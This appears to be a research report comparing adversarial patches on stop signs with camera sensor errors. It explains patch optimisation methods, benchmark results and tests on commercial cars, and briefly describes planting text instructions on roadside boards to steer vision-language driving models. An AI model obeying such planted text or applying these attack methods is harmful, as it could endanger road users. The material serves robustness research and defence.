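# Adversarial patches on stop signs and sensor error in unaltered scenes: two robustness problems in computer vision

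## Two ways to misread a stop sign

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture shows and where they are. Cars use it to find lanes, pedestrians, other vehicles and road signs. Most current systems rely on deep neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that engineers fit to large collections of labelled pictures. A network that does well on pictures like those in its collection may do badly on others. Researchers call this a problem of robustness, but they use the word loosely. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) found in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that researchers used it to mean accuracy on new test images, performance in new surroundings and resistance to attack.

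Two robustness problems can make a car drive past a stop sign. In the first, someone has put a pattern on the sign that was computed to fool the recogniser. In the second, the sign is unaltered, but the camera has recorded it wrongly. The two failures look alike to a passenger, but the research on them is in largely separate literatures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves out flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. Drenkow and colleagues excluded studies that deal only with attacks.

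### From the sign to the brakes

Daylight reflects off the stop sign and enters the camera's lens, which focuses it onto the image sensor. A photodiode at each pixel turns the light into electric charge, which the camera collects for a short time (the exposure) and then reads out as numbers. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) gives a compact model of this step, in which the sensor clips any charge above its full-well capacity (the most it can hold), multiplies the result by a gain and rounds it to a whole number. With *b* bits per colour channel, the largest possible number is 2^*b* − 1, which is 255 for 8 bits. Every part of the scene too bright for that limit gets the same maximum value, so its detail is lost.

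The image signal processor, a camera component, turns these raw readings into a viewable image through a series of corrections that *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists. It subtracts the black level (the reading a pixel gives in darkness), makes the sensor's response to light linear, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, suppresses noise and compresses the range of brightness to what a display can show. It also restores full colour at every pixel. Some of these steps involve guesswork. A filter that removes noise can also remove fine detail, so the designer has to balance the two.

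The finished image goes to a model, which may be a classifier or a detector. A classifier gives one label to an image or to a cropped region of it. A detector finds the objects in the whole image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. A classifier that receives a crop of a stop sign has to choose some label, so its typical error is choosing the wrong one. A detector can also miss the sign entirely.

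One misread image rarely matters, because the camera takes many more as the car approaches the sign. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives 30 to 60 images a second as typical for vehicle cameras. At 25 miles per hour and 30 images a second, the car moves about 37 centimetres between images, so the camera takes more than a hundred pictures of the sign during an approach from 40 metres. A tracker links the detections in successive images into one object. It can bridge a gap of a few images and discard a sign that appears in only one. Errors therefore matter mostly when they persist across images. Random noise differs from image to image, so a tracker can smooth much of it away. A patch on the sign and a smudge on the lens both remain for the whole approach, though the patch's effect may vary with distance and angle.

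A vision model's confidence in detecting a stop sign can be uneven as a real car approaches it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers drove a car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person, with a working camera and no adversarial patch. At 10 miles per hour, they recorded a sudden loss of confidence that could make a car stop braking too early. At 25 miles per hour, all the tested models missed the sign at the same time for at least part of the approach.

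Last comes the planner, the software that decides to brake. How long it can wait follows from a formula in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026):

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

Here *v* is the speed, *a*_max the car's maximum deceleration and *L* the delay between sensing and acting. A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 40 metres from 50. If it misreads the sign until it is 20 metres away, it can still stop in time at 25 miles per hour but not at 50.

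Some cars do not separate these stages. The same paper describes end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Such a network does not have to produce a "stop sign" label that an engineer could check. The lens and sensor still come before the network, so both kinds of failure can still enter at the same points.

### What an attacker changes

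An adversarial patch is on the sign itself, so the camera may capture an accurate image of the sign and its pattern. The error occurs later, when the model processes that image.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen in order to make a model err. In the classic laboratory version, the attacker changes the pixels of a digital file by amounts too small for a person to notice. This requires access to the image after the camera has produced it, which someone standing at a junction does not normally have. An adversarial patch avoids this problem because it is a printed pattern, computed to make a vision model err, that covers a small area of the scene itself. The patch is visible, but the attacker can use any colours inside it. In the best-known demonstration, stickers led a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. More recent designs try to make patches less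 noticeable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches with natural-looking textures, fitted to the edges of traffic signs, away from the numbers and arrows that drivers look at.

An adversarial patch is, by definition, computed to mislead a machine. A band sticker or graffiti may also confuse a recogniser, but whoever put it there was not trying to mislead a machine. In this report, a scene is unaltered if nobody has changed an object in it for that purpose, so a sign with ordinary graffiti still counts as unaltered.

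Any claim about an attack or defence depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker targeting road signs may want the system to miss a real sign (a hiding attack), report a sign that is not there (an appearing attack), or mistake one sign for another. With a patch, the attacker can change only the printed area.

Results most often depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also describe gray-box attacks, in which the attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters. They acknowledge that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test a system against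 the worst case. Someone attacking a commercially available car would more plausibly compute a patch on another model and hope that it transfers to the car's model, but it often doesn't. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports much lower success against commercial systems than earlier work had led people to expect, and suggests that the system around the model is part of the reason.

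### What goes wrong when nobody interferes

Sensor error is an unintended difference between the recorded image and the scene that arises in the lens, the sensor or the camera's processing. The most familiar form is noise, a random variation in pixel values. Flare, as *PaniCar* (2025) defines it, comes from light scattering within the lens system, often from a bright source, and leaves shapes in the image that are not in the scene. Saturation occurs when a pixel reaches its full-well capacity, the most charge it can hold, and any brighter light is clipped to the same value. Sensor error also includes faults such as dead pixels and failures in the electronics behind the sensor.

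The words "with nobody intending it" are necessary because attackers can also reach this part of the chain. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) concerns attackers who interfere with the sensor's signal without altering the sign. The point of entry is therefore a good first clue to which failure has occurred, but not proof.

Fog, dust and rain need a category of their own, visibility degradation, which is a loss of image information between the object and the camera. A camera in fog can be working perfectly and correctly record that very little light from the sign has reached it. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort degradations by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing, or the transfer of data and the wider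 system. Weather falls under the environment and noise under the sensor. They argue for sorting by cause because degradations that look alike can arise differently. A lens out of focus, a moving car and excessive processing all produce blur, but focus blur depends on how far away things are, motion blur on movement during the exposure, and processing blur on neither. A detector that handles the artificial blur in a standard test may still fail on a real picture from a moving car.

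The effects of the scene and the camera are sometimes hard to separate. Low light is a condition of the scene, but the camera's adjustments to it can also degrade the image. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves, a higher gain amplifies noise, and a wider aperture, as *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) illustrates, throws the background out of focus. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) argues more broadly that the hardest images may come from several such factors acting together. Glare also involves both the scene and the camera, since a low sun causes flare and saturation in the camera.

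Road investigations usually have no reason to make this distinction, and they often count both kinds of case together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes and groups "glare and airborne obscurants" together. The follow-up letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), defines reduced visibility as circumstances "such as airborne obscurants or light sources" that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This definition may exclude ordinary rain and darkness, since wipers and headlights can deal with them.

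This is sensible for a regulator, which needs to know whether the system noticed that its view had become unreliable and warned the driver in time. That matters equally in dust and in sunlight. But the nine crashes are not necessarily all cases of sensor error. The letter does ask Tesla for separate detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, which is the kind of data that would let someone divide the crashes by cause.

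### A clear view of something unfamiliar

A model can also fail on an unaltered object, in clear air and with a working camera, because nothing like that object was in its training pictures. Drenkow and colleagues explain the difference using a street sign recogniser built for one region. Snow there may be so rare that its probability falls below some small threshold δ, but it is still in the tail of the same distribution as the sunny days. In another country, the sign designs, languages and surroundings are different, and the probabilities themselves change. They call this a distribution shift. The common term "out-of-distribution" is broader and less helpful here, because the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues applies it to data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment, which could include a foggy morning as well as a foreign sign. The distinction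 matters in practice because a better camera doesn't help a model that wasn't trained on the kind of sign in front of it.

A printed patch has no obvious place in this scheme. Drenkow and colleagues treat attacks as interventions on the finished image, which fits laboratory attacks that alter pixels. A patch changes the scene before the image is captured, covering part of the sign much as a leafy branch might. The two differ little physically, but someone chose the patch for its effect on a model.

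### The contrast in brief

| | Adversarial patch | Sensor error in an unaltered scene |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A person with a goal | Nobody; it comes from physics, wear, dirt or the camera's own processing |
| What changes | The object, before its light reaches the lens | The record of the object, in the lens, the sensor or the processor |
| Size and spread in the image | Often large changes in colour, within a small area | Noise: usually small changes across the whole image. Flare and saturation: strong changes over a region. Dead pixels: single points |
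| Whether it reacts to a defence | Yes; an attacker who learns of the defence can compute a new patch | No |
| What a good defence would have to show | That it holds against an attacker who knows how it works | That errors stay rare across the conditions a car really meets, and that the system notices when its view is no longer good enough |

Most differences between the two fields follow from the row about reacting to a defence. A filter that removes a certain kind of noise this year will still remove it from the same sort of camera next year. Evidence that a patch defence works becomes outdated much faster. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers testing defences against weak attackers and publishing them, only for stronger attacks to break them. Tests for sensor error can mislead in a different way. Average accuracy gives most weight to common conditions, so, as Drenkow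 and colleagues point out, a model can score well without ever handling the rare ones properly.

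## How a patch on a stop sign works, and how it fares on cars people can buy

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows and shifts in the camera's image, so a pattern that fools the model in one picture may fail in the next. Researchers computed most early adversarial examples for a single image file, and a small change in angle, distance or lighting often made them fail.

### Averaging over views

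Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes of view into the calculation. The older method starts from an image *x* and a wrong label *y*_t that the attacker wants. It looks for an altered image *x*′ that makes the model as confident as possible in that label:

$$\max_{x'} \ \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon$$

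*P*(*y*_t | *x*′) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Everything here depends on one image. The new method, called expectation over transformation, replaces that image with a range of views:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

*t* is one change in the view, such as "farther away, turned by 20 degrees and darker", and *T* is the distribution from which the attacker draws such changes. The model receives the picture *t*(*x*′), and 𝔼 is the average over all these draws. In the last term, *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label comes out can replace log *P* with the model's error on the correct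 label, and then search for the pattern with the highest expected error across distances, angles and lightings.

Averaging over views matters because it selects against patterns that depend on the exact pixel values of one photograph, which fail when the camera moves. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in nine others, while pattern B gives it 0.6 in all ten. Pattern A is better for the one view, but its average log-probability over the ten is about −4.1, against about −0.5 for pattern B, so B scores much higher.

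To find the best pattern, the attacker draws a new batch of random views at each step, calculates how small changes to the pattern would alter the average result across those views, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. This calculation uses the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input), so the published method is a white-box attack.

Athalye and colleagues first tried it on 1,000 ordinary photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each. Over 1,000 random views per image, the model gave that label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each one 100 times. The model labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

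A patch that must work across a wider range of views generally has to change the object more, which is one reason patches that work on roads tend to be visible. The distribution *T* is the attacker's guess at what a camera will encounter. Because the attacker can include random noise and colour errors in *T* and average over them, ordinary sensor noise is poor protection against a patch. A narrower choice of *T* could produce a pattern that works only when the camera is disturbed in a particular way.

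Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to the rest of the scene:

$$\max_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,l}\left[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, t, x, l))\right]$$

In this formula *p* is the patch, *x* a randomly chosen background image, *l* a random location in it, and *y*_t again the label the attacker wants. The operator *A* transforms the patch by *t* and pastes it into the background at *l*. The formula has no penalty for looking different, because the patch does not have to resemble anything. Because the formula averages over backgrounds, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

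In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may hold several things. It therefore learns to pick out the most prominent one, and a patch can be more prominent to the model than any real object. They expected that a detector, by contrast, would probably label the patch itself as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture.

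### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. Their algorithm, RP₂ (Robust Physical Perturbations), also averages over views, but it draws many of them from real photographs of a sign at different distances and angles because, they argued, purely synthetic changes can miss subtle physical effects. It also confines the pattern to the sign's surface and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The researchers made the black and white stickers look like graffiti or abstract art so that passers-by would not find them suspicious.

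The researchers attacked a small classifier that they had trained on 17 kinds of American road sign, with 91% accuracy on its test set. In the laboratory, they photographed the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. The classifier called it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15, which is the source of the often-quoted 100% success rate. Some of these results were close, such as the one at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the speed limit sign a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15.

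For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone camera to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away. They took every tenth frame of the video, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on it. The classifier labeled the sign with the art stickers as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames. It labeled a clean sign, filmed the same way, as a stop sign every time. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

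These were strong results for a printed pattern, but the researchers had cropped the images by hand, and a real car has to find the sign first. When the researchers used a partly random crop that still held most of the sign, the first classifier gave the chosen wrong label about 70% of the time and some wrong label about 90% of the time. So the attack worked better with exact cropping but did not entirely depend on it.

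### The dispute over detectors

Four researchers at the University of Illinois thought the cropping mattered far more than that. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers considered the effect so plain that they saw no point in testing its statistical significance.

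They gave several reasons why a classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector. Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the tests had not really shown that the pattern could survive either. Detectors place their boxes inaccurately, so the pattern appears at varying positions within the box. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop removed. The classifier took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker may have needed to change fewer pixels. They added that fooling a road sign classifier alone threatens nobody, because no application needs to label signs that someone has already cropped.

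The experiment supported a narrower conclusion than the paper's title may suggest. It used stickers that RP₂ had computed to fool a classifier, so it did not show what a pattern computed to fool a detector could do. Lu and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to make a stop sign that fooled a detector. They claimed only that there was no evidence of a physical object that fooled one, not that detectors were immune.

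Two months later, three of the four researchers produced such evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used videos of a camera approaching stop signs to compute patterns that would lower the average score Faster R-CNN gave the sign over many frames. Tiny changes were enough to fool the detector on a single image, but fooling it across many views required drastic changes to the whole face of the sign. They printed three versions, and only the most extreme fooled the detector with any regularity.

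Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of this sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. Against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 22 of 65 frames and the ordinary one in 20 of 61. The pattern doesn't explain the missed detections against the sky, since the detector missed the ordinary sign about as often. When the researchers confined the pattern to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would be, it worked only occasionally. They suggested that the step in which a detector predicts its boxes acts as a natural defence.

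Stickers did succeed the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP₂ to YOLO v2, a detector that divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each. An attack on a classifier has to change one set of probabilities. Here, any of 1,805 boxes could give the sign away, so the attacker has to push down the highest stop sign probability among them:

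$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b} \ P(s, b, \text{stop sign}, f_\theta(x))$$

Here *f*_θ(*x*) is the detector's full output for the image *x*, *s* runs over the grid cells, and *b* runs over the boxes in each cell. If the largest of these probabilities is below the detector's threshold, the detector reports no stop sign. The researchers minimised the average of this maximum over many views. They also varied the sign's position in the image, because their first patterns failed when the sign moved.

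They filmed the altered sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the pattern. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign. The stickers were two rectangles on the sign, and the poster covered all of it.

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
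|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

This established that a sticker can hide a stop sign from a detector, but also that the effect shrinks quickly as conditions get harder for the attacker. On the detector the stickers were made for, their success rate was about 20 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors. On a detector they weren't made for, they worked in fewer than one in five outdoor frames.

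The starting distance limits what the result means for a car. The videos begin 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, but the car in the earlier braking example needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, so it should already have been braking. The researchers also acknowledged that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could make the pattern fail by hiding its details from the camera. Fog or blur severe enough to spoil a patch may also spoil the sign.

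### Patches on 14,651 photographed signs

A few videos of one sign can prove that an attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it would work. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, *REAP*, to measure this on a large scale. They took 8,433 street photographs from around the world, containing 14,651 traffic signs, and simulated how a flat patch would look on each sign. One transformation fits the patch to the sign's angle and size. Another matches it to the light in the photograph using the formula α*P* + β, where *P* is the patch, α the contrast and β the brightness. To check the simulation, they photographed 11 real signs with and without a real patch, in four scenes with different lighting, and compared the 44 pairs of photographs with their simulated versions.

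They then computed one patch for each type of sign, with full knowledge of the detector. The figures below are the percentages of signs that each of three undefended detectors missed or mislabeled.

| | No patch | One patch, 10 × 10 inches | One patch, 10 × 20 inches | Two patches, 10 × 20 inches each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
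| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 62.8 |

The smallest patch added between 11 and 18 percentage points to the error rate. It would cover about 13% of a stop sign 30 inches across, and the two large patches would cover more than half. Hingun and colleagues point out that earlier successful attacks on real stop signs used patches of roughly the largest size, which explains their high success rates. YOLOF got more signs wrong with no patch than Faster R-CNN did with the small one.

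Patches had seemed much more effective in simpler tests. When the researchers pasted patches onto a drawing of a sign, as many earlier studies had done, the small patch defeated YOLOF on 88.6% of the signs it would otherwise have detected. The figure was 38.9% on real photographs in a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 sign types. Across settings, the gap averaged 50 to 60 percentage points. Success on drawings was also a poor guide to which signs were most vulnerable.

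Lighting accounted for much of the difference. A patch in shade is darker and has less contrast than the digital image the attacker computed. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Errors in the patch's angle mattered less.

REAP probably understates what a determined attacker could do in one respect, because each patch in the main test was made from only five example photographs. In other respects, it makes the attack easier than it would be on a real car. The attacker in REAP knows everything about the detector and needs to fool it in only one picture of each sign, but a car takes many pictures and its manufacturer doesn't publish the model.

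### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* provides the most direct evidence on real products. The researchers borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They had agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which, so the paper uses the names C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to attack.

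The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already carried over from one model to another in physical tests. RP₂ is the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. SIB, as the paper calls it, comes from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). Jia and colleagues published FTE in 2022 and had demonstrated it on one unnamed commercial car. None of the three teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the original models, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

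The researchers had no access to the models in these cars, so they computed each pattern on a public model, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two public models and five functions give 30 combinations. They drove each car towards the sign three times per combination, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

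The patterns had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The reported rates ranged from 18.9% for RP₂ (the outdoor sticker figure in the table above) to 89.8% for FTE. FTE, the only one of the three with an earlier success on a commercial car, failed in every combination here.

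Both successes were against C2's stop sign function. An RP₂ pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and an SIB pattern computed on YOLO v5 each hid the sign in all three runs. The paper's "100%" refers to these two patterns. The other four patterns had no effect on that function, and none of the six affected the car's speed limit recognition. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer but could not explain why a major brand's product was easier to fool in this way than the academic models.

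With only three runs per combination, a pattern that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers could not do many more runs, because thirty per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed. They also tested only at low speed and in steady sunshine. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of the five brands, which assumes that each brand's other models use the same system as the model tested.

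Even so, the gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is large, and it is in the same direction as REAP's results. Each step towards realistic conditions has made patches less effective. The experiment tested only hiding attacks, not whether these cars would report a sign that isn't there or read a stop sign as a speed limit.

### A memory for signs

While looking for a reason for the low success rate, the researchers found that some of the cars store a sign's type and location until they have driven past it. Earlier work had ignored this feature, which they call spatial memorisation. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 treated the sign as still present in every run. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three displayed the speed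 limit on passing it. By comparison, an ordinary tracker keeps an object for at most about three seconds after losing sight of it.

The feature makes sense for driving because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. But it also means that a pattern meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could store the sign, while one meant to make a false sign appear needs to work only once.

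Suppose that an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding at each of *n* moments, and that the moments are independent of each other. Then

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, hiding succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and appearing succeeds almost exactly 100% of the time. For a weak attack with *p* = 0.3, hiding is practically impossible, but appearing still succeeds 97% of the time.

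The usual way of scoring attacks doesn't account for this difference. *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, defines success as the share of video frames in which the detector is fooled. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that fooling a majority of frames should be enough, since a real system would probably act on the majority. In a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames can fail because the car detects the sign in the other 10%.

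Neighbouring frames are not independent, though. Two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly the same, so a pattern that fools the model in one will usually fool it in the next. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would be 90%. The actual probability of hiding a sign is therefore somewhere between 35% and 90%. If the moments succeeded or failed together on half of all approaches and were independent on the other half, hiding would succeed about 62% of the time and appearing about 95%. Correlation between frames thus makes it easier to hide a sign and slightly harder to make one appear. The rooftop runs suggest that the correlation can be strong, at least from one approach to the next in the same light, since the three runs had the same outcome in all 30 combinations.

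The paper's own metric allows for some of this by counting stretches of road instead of frames. Let *d* be the distance over which the model normally detects the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest view of the sign that is enough to store it. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so the approach offers *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign. The researchers divide the approach into *k* equal stretches and measure the share of frames, *f*ᵢ, in which the attack succeeds in each. The estimated success rates for the whole system are

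$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(f_i^{\text{HA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{kvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - f_i^{\text{AA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{kvt}}$$

HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack. The exponent is the number of chances that fall within one stretch. If the success rate is the same everywhere, the formulas reduce to the simpler ones above, with *n* = *d*/(*vt*). Both sets of formulas treat the chances as independent, so they may underestimate the success of hiding attacks that tend to succeed or fail throughout an approach.

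The researchers printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors over 30 metres, first on the models they were computed for and then on six others. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Own model: frames fooled | Own model: SysHA | Six other models: frames fooled | Six other models: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
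| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails if it works poorly over even one range of distances. RP₂ fooled its own model in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Appearing attacks have a higher success rate at the system level than frame by frame. SIB's appearing attack fooled its own model in about a third as many frames as its hiding attack did, yet its SysAA was 87.6%, while the hiding attack's SysHA was 45.1%.

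### How much the memory explains

The researchers call spatial memorisation one potential major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars, and their recalculated transfer rates of 11% to 14.5% are much closer to 6.67% than the original figures were. But the results for individual cars don't fit this explanation neatly. C2 was the only car that any pattern fooled, even though it had spatial memorisation, while C1 resisted all six stop sign patterns without it. The patterns may have failed on C1 simply because they transferred badly to its model.

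C2's memory also makes its two failures more serious than they look. C2 had stored an unaltered stop sign after seeing it for one second. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, yet with these two patterns C2 didn't recognise the sign long enough to display it in any of the three approaches.

The low speed also gave the cars in the rooftop test many more chances to recognise each sign than they would get on an ordinary road, so some of the 28 failed attacks might have worked in traffic. For example, if an attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each second, it would keep working for 22 seconds about one time in ten. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers the same 50 metres in about 4.5 seconds, and the attack would keep working for that long more than 60% of the time.

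SysHA can also give the car credit for a detection that comes too late to help, because it counts a hiding attack as defeated if the system stores the sign at any point before passing it. This is reasonable for a system that displays signs to a driver, but for a car that brakes by itself, first recognising a stop sign from 8 metres away at 25 miles per hour is too late. With RP₂'s figures on its own model, that speed and a storage time of one second, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 11% over the full 30 metres and about 43% over the part beyond 10 metres, where braking could still help.

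These corrections mean that 6.67%, which was measured on four sign displays at walking pace, is a poor estimate of the risk to a car that drives itself through a junction. They don't show that the patches would work as well on commercial cars as the original papers reported for academic models. A self-driving car may have other protection, such as a map that already contains the stop sign. The test cars had to rely on their cameras because the signs on the roof were not on any map.

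The same memory makes cars more vulnerable to appearing attacks. If the system recognises a false stop sign for a second, it could remember the sign until the car has passed it, and a car that acts on it may brake in moving traffic. The formulas suggest that manufacturers should worry about this more than about hidden signs. This is still a prediction for these four cars, because nobody in this experiment tried an appearing attack on them.

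### Words on signs

All the attacks above depend on a pattern that means nothing to a person. Some newer driving systems are open to another kind of attack because they use vision-language models, which take in both images and text. These models can describe a scene in words or use that description to choose what to do next. They can also read writing in the scene, so an attacker could put an instruction such as "keep going" on a roadside board, and the model might follow it.

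Printed words are still an adversarial example if someone chose them to make the model err, but the attacker doesn't have to optimise them over different views. Expectation over transformation is used because a computed pattern tends to stop working when the distance or the light changes. Large printed letters don't have that problem, since sign makers designed them to stay legible from a moving car. The attacker may not need the model's parameters either, because a sentence that misleads one model has some chance of misleading another that learned to read from similar text.

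Certified defences against patches rely on the patch covering only a small area, so they would not obviously help against a board beside the road, which can be as large as a real sign. The system also cannot ignore all writing in the scene, because a useful driving model, like a human driver, has to obey temporary signs that say "road closed" or "detour". It therefore needs some way to judge whether a sign has authority, which the stop sign detectors in these experiments did not need.

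## How a camera misrecords an untouched scene

A vision model can receive a flawed image of a stop sign even when nothing is stuck to the sign. Errors can arise as early as the lens, and a few arise only while the image travels from the camera to the car's computer.

### Dirt, defocus and flare

Dust, mud or water on the lens blocks some of the light and scatters the rest. The lens cannot focus on anything that close, so a speck usually appears as a soft, half-transparent blot. A driver can wipe dirt off the outside, but a workshop has to remove dirt between the lens elements.

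Defocus spreads each point of the scene over a small disc, which does more harm when a sign is smaller in the image. Suppose a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 19 pixels across at a distance of 40 metres and 76 pixels across at 10 metres. A blur 4 pixels wide would merge the letters of the distant sign but leave the near one legible.

Flare typically leaves a row of coloured spots across the image, and one of them may cover a sign. Flare comes up in the US investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

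In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed the ways each part of a vehicle camera can fail. They simulated many of these failures, in 130 variants, and ran six detectors on the altered street photographs. They scored each detector on finding cars, using average precision, which combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for two of the detectors.

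| Simulated failure | Where it arises | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87 | 89 |
| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | Lens | 86 | 88 |
| Scratches, average of 16 patterns | Lens | 83 | 87 |
| Raindrops, average of 5 patterns | Lens | 71 | 74 |
| Raindrops, worst of 5 patterns | Lens | 38 | 41 |
| Flare | Lens | 60 | 57 |
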